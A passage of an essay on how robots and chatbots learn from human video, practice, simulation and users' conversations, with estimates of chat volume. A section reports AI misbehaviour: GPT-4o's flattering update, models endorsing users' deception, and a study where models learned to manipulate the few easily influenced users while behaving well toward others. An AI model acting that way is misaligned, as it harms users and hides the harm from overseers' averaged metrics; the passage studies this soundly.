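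Other groups have kept the robot data fixed and varied only the human video. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports tests with five amounts of video, from zero to 7,831 hours, in which a real robot's success on four tasks rose with each increase. Two more studies found less consistent results. In *EgoStudy* (2026), Yuan, Guo and colleagues trained two kinds of model and tested them in simulated kitchens. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compares two ways of labelling the movements in a video. One tracks the hands, as NVIDIA did. In the other, a model learns its own labels from how each image changes into the next.

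| Experiment | Hours of human video | Successful attempts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, first model | about 19 → 1,853 | 38.3 → 43.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, second model | about 19 → 1,853 | 39.6 → 45.4 |
| *LAPT-Scale*, hand tracking | 0 → 1,000 → 3,000 → 5,000 | 55.0 → 58.3 → 75.0 → 55.0 |
| *LAPT-Scale*, learned labels | 0 → 1,000 → 3,000 → 5,000 | 55.0 → 63.3 → 80.0 → 85.0 |

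Yuan and colleagues got 13 or 14 more successes in 240 attempts with a hundred times as much video. In the hand-tracking experiment, success on a task with a cup rose from 50 percent to 100 percent, then fell to 40 percent. With 20 attempts each time, luck in the attempts can't explain a fall that large, though one bad training run could. The learned labels did better with the same 5,000 hours of video, so the video contained useful information that the hand tracking had failed to extract.

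More human video also helps with some parts of a movement more than others. Yuan and colleagues found that it made their models about 20 percent more accurate at predicting where a real robot's wrist should go, but brought no consistent improvement in predicting how the wrist should turn or what the fingertips should do. They suggest this is because robot hands are too unlike human ones and hand tracking is too inaccurate. Zheng and colleagues had 11 times as much video and got better results with fingers. When they left the fingers out of the training, their robot often gripped a pair of tongs too weakly or closed its hand too early.

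The variety of the video mattered more than the number of hours. Yuan and colleagues compared training on a mixture of sources with training on a similar amount of video from a single collection of tabletop tasks, and the error in wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as large with the single collection. Detailed captions also worked better than two-word captions, such as a verb and an object, so even learning arm movements benefited from a description of what the person was doing, in this case written by another model.

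Human video doesn't yet replace steering a robot, but it can reduce how much steering a new task needs. Zheng and colleagues added a training stage in which the model learned from 50 hours of people and four hours of a robot doing similar tasks at the same kind of table. The model could then fold a shirt with 88 percent success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It unscrewed water bottles with 55 percent success, given one robot demonstration per bottle. Models trained without the large collection of video, or without the added stage, failed.

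### What simulation leaves out

A developer can run thousands of copies of a simulated kitchen at once and never has to clean one. The simulator also gives exact values for every force, though only because somebody programmed them. Cloth, liquids and anything sticky are hard to simulate accurately, and a robot may learn to exploit errors in the physics. Building varied scenes takes work too, although general AI models may soon do much of it. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra to generate both simulated environments and training data.

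People are harder to simulate than peanut butter. Cursor's engineers trained on live users partly because they found a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it, and a dinner guest is harder still. A developer could have a language model play the guest, but the simulated guest would take offence when the model predicted that people would, so the robot would mostly learn what was already in the model.

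### Practice and correction on the real robot

In their main experiment, Amin and colleagues let π*0.6 try each task after it had learned by imitation. They recorded whether it succeeded, and in some attempts an expert operator took over when it went wrong. A takeover shows the robot how to recover from a mistake it has just made, which a demonstration recorded in advance can do only by luck.

Most of the recordings from this stage contain no takeover, though, and many are of failures. To learn from them, the system has to work out which movements helped. It uses a second network that looks at the scene and estimates how many time steps remain until the task is finished. Each step counts as −1, so a robot that is 500 steps from a folded shirt has a value of −500. The advantage of what it did over the next N steps is:

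$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here r is the reward for a step and V is the estimated value. Suppose that 50 steps later the network estimates 400 steps to go. The advantage is −50 − 400 + 500, or +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it had dropped the shirt and now had 600 steps to go, the advantage would be −50 − 600 + 500, or −150.

If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the system adds the words "Advantage: positive" to that part of the recording. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. The model then trains on all the labeled recordings, good and bad. When the robot goes back to work, its input includes "Advantage: positive", so it makes the kind of movement that had that label in training.

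Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures on the two hardest tasks, folding mixed laundry and making espresso. The final model succeeded about 90 percent of the time or more on every task except mixed laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same method to humanoid robots in shops.

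The robot could learn a good deal without takeovers. After two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, with no human corrections, it folded 50 percent more items per hour. In another test, the researchers counted a shirt as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. Folding a shirt with the collar facing up is a small social convention, and the robot learned to follow it from people's verdicts, at least for one orange T-shirt that always started in the same position.

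Amin and colleagues say takeovers are best for fixing large mistakes. Takeovers interrupt the robot, vary in quality even when experts do them, and can't improve subtle things such as speed. This fits Silver and Sutton's view that a system has to learn from the results of its own actions to surpass its teachers. But π*0.6 first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and people still had to judge its attempts and put the laundry back. The learning algorithm also mattered, since two standard alternatives given the same recordings struggled to improve on the imitation-only model.

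An operator who corrects a robot by taking the controls, fixing the problem and handing control back is teaching it in a fairly narrow way. A cook would say "not that knife, it's for the fish", which applies to every future meal. Amin and colleagues' method uses takeovers and verdicts, and has no obvious place for such a remark.

### How far a general model gets with a borrowed body

Language models can plan kitchen tasks for robots, which suggests that knowing what to do in a kitchen doesn't require bodily experience. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to plan a robot's actions, such as fetching a rag before cleaning up a spill, but other software had to move the arm. A year later, Google trained a similar model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could produce the movements itself. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify exact gripper positions and that it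 briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models. But it pauses for seconds between movements, so it is too slow to catch a falling cup.

Progress since then has been very fast, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot control. The best system completed at least 80 percent of attempts on 43 percent of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25 percent of tasks three months earlier.

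Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with ten simulated tasks. Each model got five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and objects. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine. The models did best where the hard part was working out the answer, or where the objects were rigid and the goal was exact. They failed with loose cloth, which π*0.6 can handle after practice. The comparison is inexact because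 one robot was real and the other simulated, and they had different hands. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if text conveys most of what to do and much less of how it feels to do it.

Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the second problem in *HomeBody*. Their system, built at Caltech and Stanford, lets Astra direct a real humanoid through a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down and opening a drawer. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra used the robot's recordings to build a simulated copy of the room as a kind of memory. Astra then chose a skill, saw what happened and tried again if it failed.

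A person asked the robot to put the coffee bags together and throw out the milk and juice that had gone bad. In another task, someone said "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", and the robot remembered which drawer to open, although the medicine was out of view. It needed no training in that kitchen and no extra training in movement, as its physical skills came ready-made in the library. Huh and colleagues describe two successful demonstrations but give no success rate, so it is hard to tell how often the robot succeeds. The demonstrations do show that a model can get its idea of a tidy kitchen from existing records, without having tidied one.

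Anthropic found a similar division when it tested language models on robots. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a previously trained controller.

A case from the simulated contest RoboColiseum is harder to classify. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, says that four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions but lost to the best of them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one attempt, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When instructed to hold the pot by the handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands.

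Reporting bias could explain this mistake, since people seldom write that they picked up a pot by its handles. But the model surely had information about handles, because any cookware catalogue mentions them. It resembles Ryle's chess player, who knows the maxim but doesn't see that it applies. One sentence corrected the mistake, which is an encouraging sign that robots can learn from the people around them, provided those people notice what needs saying.

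By contrast, Google DeepMind's latest robot model was trained specifically to produce movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate was 93 percent at closing a toolbox and 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, compared with 0 percent at both for an earlier model.

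DeepMind also tried it on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid took loose metal brackets from a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96 percent success. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number or length of the attempts. If the figure is for single brackets, the robot would place 20 in a row correctly only 44 percent of the time.

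Even here, a second model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. So robot data seems to add mainly dexterity, which in Collins's terms is somatic knowledge. The factory job needed very little of his collective kind, since handling a bracket takes little social understanding.

### How often the data shows people as partners

In most of this data, people appear as a pair of hands or as an unseen operator, even though other people were around when some of it was recorded. Zheng and colleagues' video, for example, comes from places including homes, flower shops, clothing shops and repair shops, and people who work in shops spend much of the day with customers.

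But the model can't learn much from the customers. Suppose one frowns at a bouquet, so the florist swaps a rose for a lily. The model has to predict what the florist's hands do next from only the current image and a written instruction, with no sound. By the time she reaches for the lily, she is looking at the flowers, so the frown is no longer in the image. The model learns how to pull out a rose without learning that the frown was the reason.

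Preparing the data probably removes more of this. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours of raw video, cut it into complete actions, and dropped clips in which software couldn't follow the hands, leaving 1,853 hours. Some of the discarded video must have shown people talking, waiting, or watching somebody else work, which is when a guest decides whether to offer help.

Researchers have studied robots as partners more directly, mostly on a small scale or in simulation. The PARTNR benchmark pairs a language model controlling a simulated robot with a partner for household tasks. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes its finding that leading models coordinated poorly and lost track of tasks. When real people took the partner's role, the human-robot pairs needed about 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together, and slightly more than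 one person working alone, so the robot was a net hindrance. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

Preferences seem much easier to learn than coordination. In 2023, Jimmy Wu and colleagues built TidyBot, a robot that puts things away where a particular person wants them. The person gives a few examples, such as a yellow shirt going in the drawer and a dark purple one in the closet. A language model turns these into a general rule, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. In written tests, its rules gave the right place for 91 percent of new objects, and the real robot put away 85 percent of objects correctly. As with the chatbots that kept notes, what the robot learned can be stated in a sentence, and it did not use its body to learn it.

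Much of what a household robot needs to know is specific to the people and place it serves. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* imagines a robot making dinner, which has to know what "spicy" means locally, whether there is a rice cooker on a high shelf, that Hector will be extra hungry after his workout, and that Aunt Barbara is coming and can't have gluten or dairy. Somebody could tell the robot nearly all of this. Being there would help when nobody thinks to tell it, for example if Hector comes home in running shoes, or if Aunt Barbara praises the food but leaves most of it.

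A robot in a home could record such things, but today's home robots are not designed to learn from them. By far the most common are vacuum cleaners, which map the floor, sometimes photograph obstacles, and mainly detect people in order to avoid them. Humanoids could collect much more. When 1X began taking orders for its Neo robot in October 2025, it planned to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do, and to use the recordings for training. To protect privacy, the system can blur people in the operator's view. This is a sensible precaution, but a robot trained on the blurred images could learn where the plates go without being able to see how people felt about washing them.

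## Whether many short conversations can equal a human upbringing

A household robot would spend a lot of time with one family, while a chatbot has short conversations with a large share of the world's adults. Most of them type a question, read the answer and leave. Together, these conversations contain far more language than any child hears, so a developer might hope that their number makes up for how little happens in each.

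### How many childhoods' worth of words people type

The BabyLM Challenge's figure of 100 million words for a childhood is a convenient unit for comparing conversations with an upbringing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 some 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or nearly 26 each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If they write as often as people did in 2025, they send about 31 billion messages a week.

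The length of a message is harder to estimate. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, give an average of 296 tokens for users' messages in WildChat and 70 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so those averages come to about 222 and 52 words. Pasted documents probably explain much of the difference, and a contract that someone pasted in is not really part of a conversation. Fifty words is therefore a safer guess. Leaving out the chatbot's own replies, the total is:

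$$1.2\text{ billion users}\times 25.7\text{ messages}\times 50\text{ words}\approx 1.54\text{ trillion words a week}$$

That is 15,400 childhoods' worth every week. In five weeks, users would type 10 trillion tokens, the amount LeCun gave for the training text of the largest language models in 2024.

Much of this would teach a model very little, so the total needs some large discounts:

| What remains | Basis | Words a week | Childhoods' worth a week |
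|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | The estimate above | 1.54 trillion | 15,400 |
| Messages the developer may use | A guess that half are off limits | 770 billion | 7,700 |
| Retries with feedback on an answer | 26.51 percent of messages, from Jin and colleagues | 204 billion | 2,040 |
| Feedback that isn't a repeat | A guess that nine-tenths repeats other feedback | 20 billion | 204 |

Even if both guesses were ten times too generous, there would still be two childhoods' worth of conversation a week. Discounting repetition also biases the comparison somewhat against the machine, because the child's 100 million words are counted in full, including several thousand repetitions of "put your shoes on".

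Someone interested mainly in social judgement might select messages by topic instead. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9 percent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. Using that figure in place of the feedback figure still leaves about 15 childhoods' worth a week.

Although the chatbot gets thousands of childhoods' worth of language in total, no single user provides close to one childhood's worth. Twenty-six messages of 50 words make 1,300 words a week, which a talkative family could speak in half an hour. At that rate, one user would need about 1,500 years to type 100 million words.

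### How the exchanges differ from growing up in a family

A child knows her parents for years, whereas conversations in WildChat average 2.54 turns, each consisting of a message and a reply. Zhao and colleagues found that only 3.7 percent of conversations went beyond ten turns. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses a later version of the collection, with 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million internet addresses, an average of about 1.4 per address over more than two years. But WildChat didn't require an account, and one person may have used several addresses, so the paper treats its results about individual users with caution.

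Ordinary ChatGPT users seem to keep using it for much longer. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Many people must by now have used ChatGPT for years. But if training treats each conversation as a separate example, it loses the connections between one person's conversations, such as preparing for a job interview in March and asking for a resignation letter in June.

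A parent also finds out whether her advice worked. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to refuse a friend who wants to borrow money, and after he sends the message it drafts, the friend stops calling. A sister who had given the same advice would probably hear about it, but the man has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

This kind of request is common. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reports from OpenAI's data that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and questions about health, made up 28.1 percent of requests in September 2026, more than any other category. The results of such advice mostly happen outside the chat. Results are easier to see in programming, where Cursor's Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. But the combined share of programming, maths and data analysis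 fell from 13.5 percent of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 4.6 percent, though some programmers may have moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the data excludes.

Users often give no sign of a problem, even when it is in the answer itself. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof had an AI model examine 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found failures in 63 percent of them, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Sometimes the chatbot had answered a slightly different question and neither side noticed. In other cases, it confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it.

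The 79 percent figure needs care because 63 percent of the conversations had only one user message, written before there was an answer to complain about. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50 percent. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The models failed much less often, and most of their failures were still invisible, but these conversations also had only one user message each. The comparison is good evidence that chatbots have improved, but only weak evidence about whether today's users notice mistakes.

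Developers could recover some of the missing results by giving the chatbot a memory and having it ask a week later, for example, how the friend took the refusal. The answers would provide information that no existing conversation contains, though some people would find the questions intrusive, and those who replied might not be typical.

A child also faces lasting consequences for what she does. If she lies to her brother, he may not believe her next week, whereas a chatbot that misleads one user starts the next conversation with its reputation intact. Dreyfus would say that a chatbot can never become an expert without such consequences. However, a training algorithm can lower the probability of a bad answer whether or not the model has feelings about it. The missing information is probably a greater obstacle to learning, since a brother's distrust shows the child which lie mattered and how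 much.

Parents teach deliberately, choosing what a child is ready for, repeating it, and checking later whether she remembers. Chatbot users mostly want help, and when there is teaching, the chatbot usually does it. About 10 percent of messages to ChatGPT ask it to tutor or teach the user, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Users who correct an answer normally stop once they have what they need. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback if they know that a model will learn from it. That seems likely, though some would deliberately teach it nonsense. Developers pay people to write and rate answers, so a chatbot has some deliberate teachers, but these people know it only through the tasks they receive.

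### What one set of weights can learn from millions of people

The chatbot has a clear advantage in the range of people it encounters. A child grows up with one family, a few schools and perhaps one or two languages. OpenAI reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English. By Rijo's figures, people aged 65 and over sent 2.7 percent of requests in September 2026, three times their share in July 2024. Conversations with people of different ages, languages and circumstances can all help train the same model.

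This matters most for things that rarely happen to any one person. If a problem comes up in one message out of a million, someone who sends 26 messages a week would raise it about once in 750 years, but a service that receives 31 billion messages a week would get about 31,000 examples in that time. The customer-support software showed the same benefit on a small scale, helping most with problems that each worker met only once or twice a year.

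Conversations with many people can cover a range of manners that no human upbringing offers. A person who wants to know how people in forty countries apologise to a mother-in-law has to rely on books, films and a few friends. A model trained on enough conversations might learn which apologies people in each country ask for help with, what they change in a draft, and what they complain about. It might even learn more about the variety of human manners than any anthropologist. But it might still know less about what upsets a particular grandmother than her ten-year-old granddaughter does.

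Pooling conversations works badly if the training removes the circumstances that explain why people differ. If half of families take their shoes off at the door and half don't, a guest can't use the average to decide what to do. A model needs to learn which families take them off, and what a guest should look for when he doesn't know. Users often supply this context in their requests, but they leave it out when it seems too obvious to mention.

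### From a conversation to a lasting change

Nothing in a conversation reaches other users unless the developer trains on it, and developers have reasons to do that only occasionally. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to continuous training is the loss of certification rather than the cost of computing. Once a developer releases a model, people test it, attack it to find weaknesses, build products around it and sometimes formally approve it. Their reports all refer to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change overnight, someone has to work out which reports still apply.

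*In-Cell Learning* proposes a way around this for models whose weights have been rounded to save space. The model would keep learning through small adjustments that leave the rounded numbers in the released file unchanged. According to the paper, one of the eight steps in its argument remains open. Cursor instead retrains and retests its model, Composer, several times a day. That is practical for a company that controls the only copy of its model, but tests can cover only the failures their designers thought of.

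The other obstacle is forgetting. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums that involved adding 1, and then on sums that involved adding 2. As it learned the second set, it quickly forgot the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights store both skills, and the algorithm adjusts them to reduce errors only on the current examples. Once sums like 1 + 4 are no longer in the training, new errors on them go uncorrected.

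One remedy is to make important weights harder to move. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues had the algorithm reduce this quantity instead of the error on the new task alone:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

The first term is the error on the new task. In the second, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. With λ at 2, moving a weight from its old value of 0.8 to 0.9 adds a penalty of 1 if its F is 100, but only 0.01 if its F is 1. The algorithm therefore makes most of its changes in weights that the old task hardly depends on. This is easier for a network that has learned a few games than for a chatbot, whose old tasks include every language and subject it can handle.

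Another remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training. *CLaaS* (2026) rehearses experience a model accumulated while in use, and reviews related methods in which the model generates its own practice examples. It also cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that larger language models forget more. The models in that study had at most about seven billion weights, so the trend may not continue in the much larger models companies now deploy.

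How much a model forgets also depends on how it is taught. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method similar to the self-distillation that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, but with a demonstration of the new skill in place of a user's complaint. The model trains on its own text, which disturbs its other skills less than copying the demonstration would. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model several skills in sequence without making it worse at the earlier ones, but a chatbot that learned from its users every week for ten years would go through more than 500 updates.

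Notes avoid both obstacles, but they don't pool what different users say. If 10,000 people each explain that a certain form must be signed in black ink, the system may save 10,000 notes and still give the next person the wrong advice. Notes can preserve a long relationship with one person, but it is the weights that can combine what the system learns from short relationships with millions of people. A human upbringing does both, because what a girl learns from years with her grandmother also affects how she treats other old people.

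### When users approve of the wrong thing

Learning from more people doesn't help if they all reward the same mistake. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and encouraging rash decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI published a fuller explanation on 2 May. It had made several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main training score, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased flattery further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The memory feature added to the effect in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did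 so generally.

OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. None of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery, and the standard ones gave good results. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' judgement is a good example of tacit knowledge, because they had noticed something that nobody was yet measuring.

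Part of the problem is that people often rate a chatbot's response before they see its consequences. Someone who has written a furious email to his manager may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls it brave and honest, before the manager has read it. Silver and Sutton wanted systems to learn from people who had experienced the results, such as someone who had eaten a cake rather than only seen the recipe.

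In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering replies made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to resolve it. Yet people rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. So even a model that learns from continued use, which seems a more serious sign of satisfaction than a rating, can be rewarded for advice that harms the user's friendships.

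A 2024 experiment by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues is more worrying, although its users were simulated. They trained models on feedback from users, only a few of whom could be manipulated into giving good ratings. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else, so an average across all users would hardly have changed. The models had learned something about people, including which ones were easily influenced, but used it in a way that parents would discourage.

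Many children learn to flatter their parents too, but a child usually depends on several people who want different things and talk to each other about her. A developer can imitate this to some extent by combining ratings with other evidence, such as expert reviews or what users think of the advice a month later. Before the update weakened it, OpenAI's main training score apparently helped limit flattery in a similar way.

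### Which conversations a developer may use

WildChat's users had to give permission twice before they could start, whereas large companies generally rely on a setting. In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six American AI developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. In August that year, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their new chats, with the switch set to allow it. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

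OpenAI, like most of its competitors, doesn't train on business customers' data by default. This is reasonable, but it excludes many of the conversations in which experienced people discuss their work. Consumers who opt out probably also differ from those who don't, since a nurse asking about a difficult patient has more reason to opt out than someone asking for a recipe. The remaining chats may therefore contain less of the judgement that people learn at work.

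Many conversations also describe people who haven't given consent. When a woman asks how to deal with her brother's drinking, she may have agreed to the use of her chat, but her brother hasn't. Removing names helps, and Zhao and colleagues used software to delete names, phone numbers and email addresses from WildChat. Removing more would protect the brother better but might also remove useful details, such as that he is younger and lost his job in May.

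A model can still expose private information after training. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce passages from its training text, including one person's name, email address and phone number. Companies can count the topics people discuss without creating this risk. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, software removed identifying details and a model sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher read them. But a category such as "relationships" leaves out the details a model would need to learn how to handle a relationship.

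Privacy also makes forgetting harder to prevent. Rehearsal works best if the developer keeps old conversations, but users reasonably expect a conversation they delete to be gone. Deleting the stored chat is much easier than removing its influence from the model's weights. Rehearsing with examples generated by the model avoids the need to keep old conversations, but it replaces what people wrote with an approximation.

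### How much online conversation still comes from people

A developer who cannot use private chats can turn to public ones, but AI now writes some of those too. The marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector and reported in October 2025 that the share of new articles written by AI had risen quickly after ChatGPT appeared, reached about half in late 2024 and then levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, and they are less reliable on text that a person and a model wrote together.

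Zhen Sun and colleagues estimated that between January 2022 and October 2024, the share of text written by AI rose from about 2 percent to 37 percent on the blogging site Medium and to 39 percent on Quora, where people answer strangers' questions. On the discussion forum Reddit, it rose only from 1.3 to 2.5 percent. Arguments among people who know a forum's habits may be less attractive to automate than articles that earn advertising money. However, the Reddit estimate is two years old, and the share has very likely risen since.

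Forum members can't always tell when a comment was written by AI. In 2025, it emerged that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some included first-person accounts of experiences that no model could have had. A system that later learned from those threads would be learning from real people's sincere replies to invented experiences.

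Developers deliberately train models on a good deal of AI-written text, and this isn't always harmful. But in 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model learns mostly from the previous one's output, it loses unusual cases first and eventually produces nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline largely stops if developers add the new text to the original human text instead of replacing it. That makes old archives more valuable, although they don't record how people's manners and language have changed since.

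Private chats don't completely solve this. About two-thirds of the writing requests that Chatterji and colleagues examined asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text the user supplied, and a user may well have got that text from another chatbot. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* predicts that most exchanges with AI systems will soon come from other AI systems, with no person directly involved. If so, an estimate based on 31 billion messages a week would greatly overstate how much a chatbot could learn from people.
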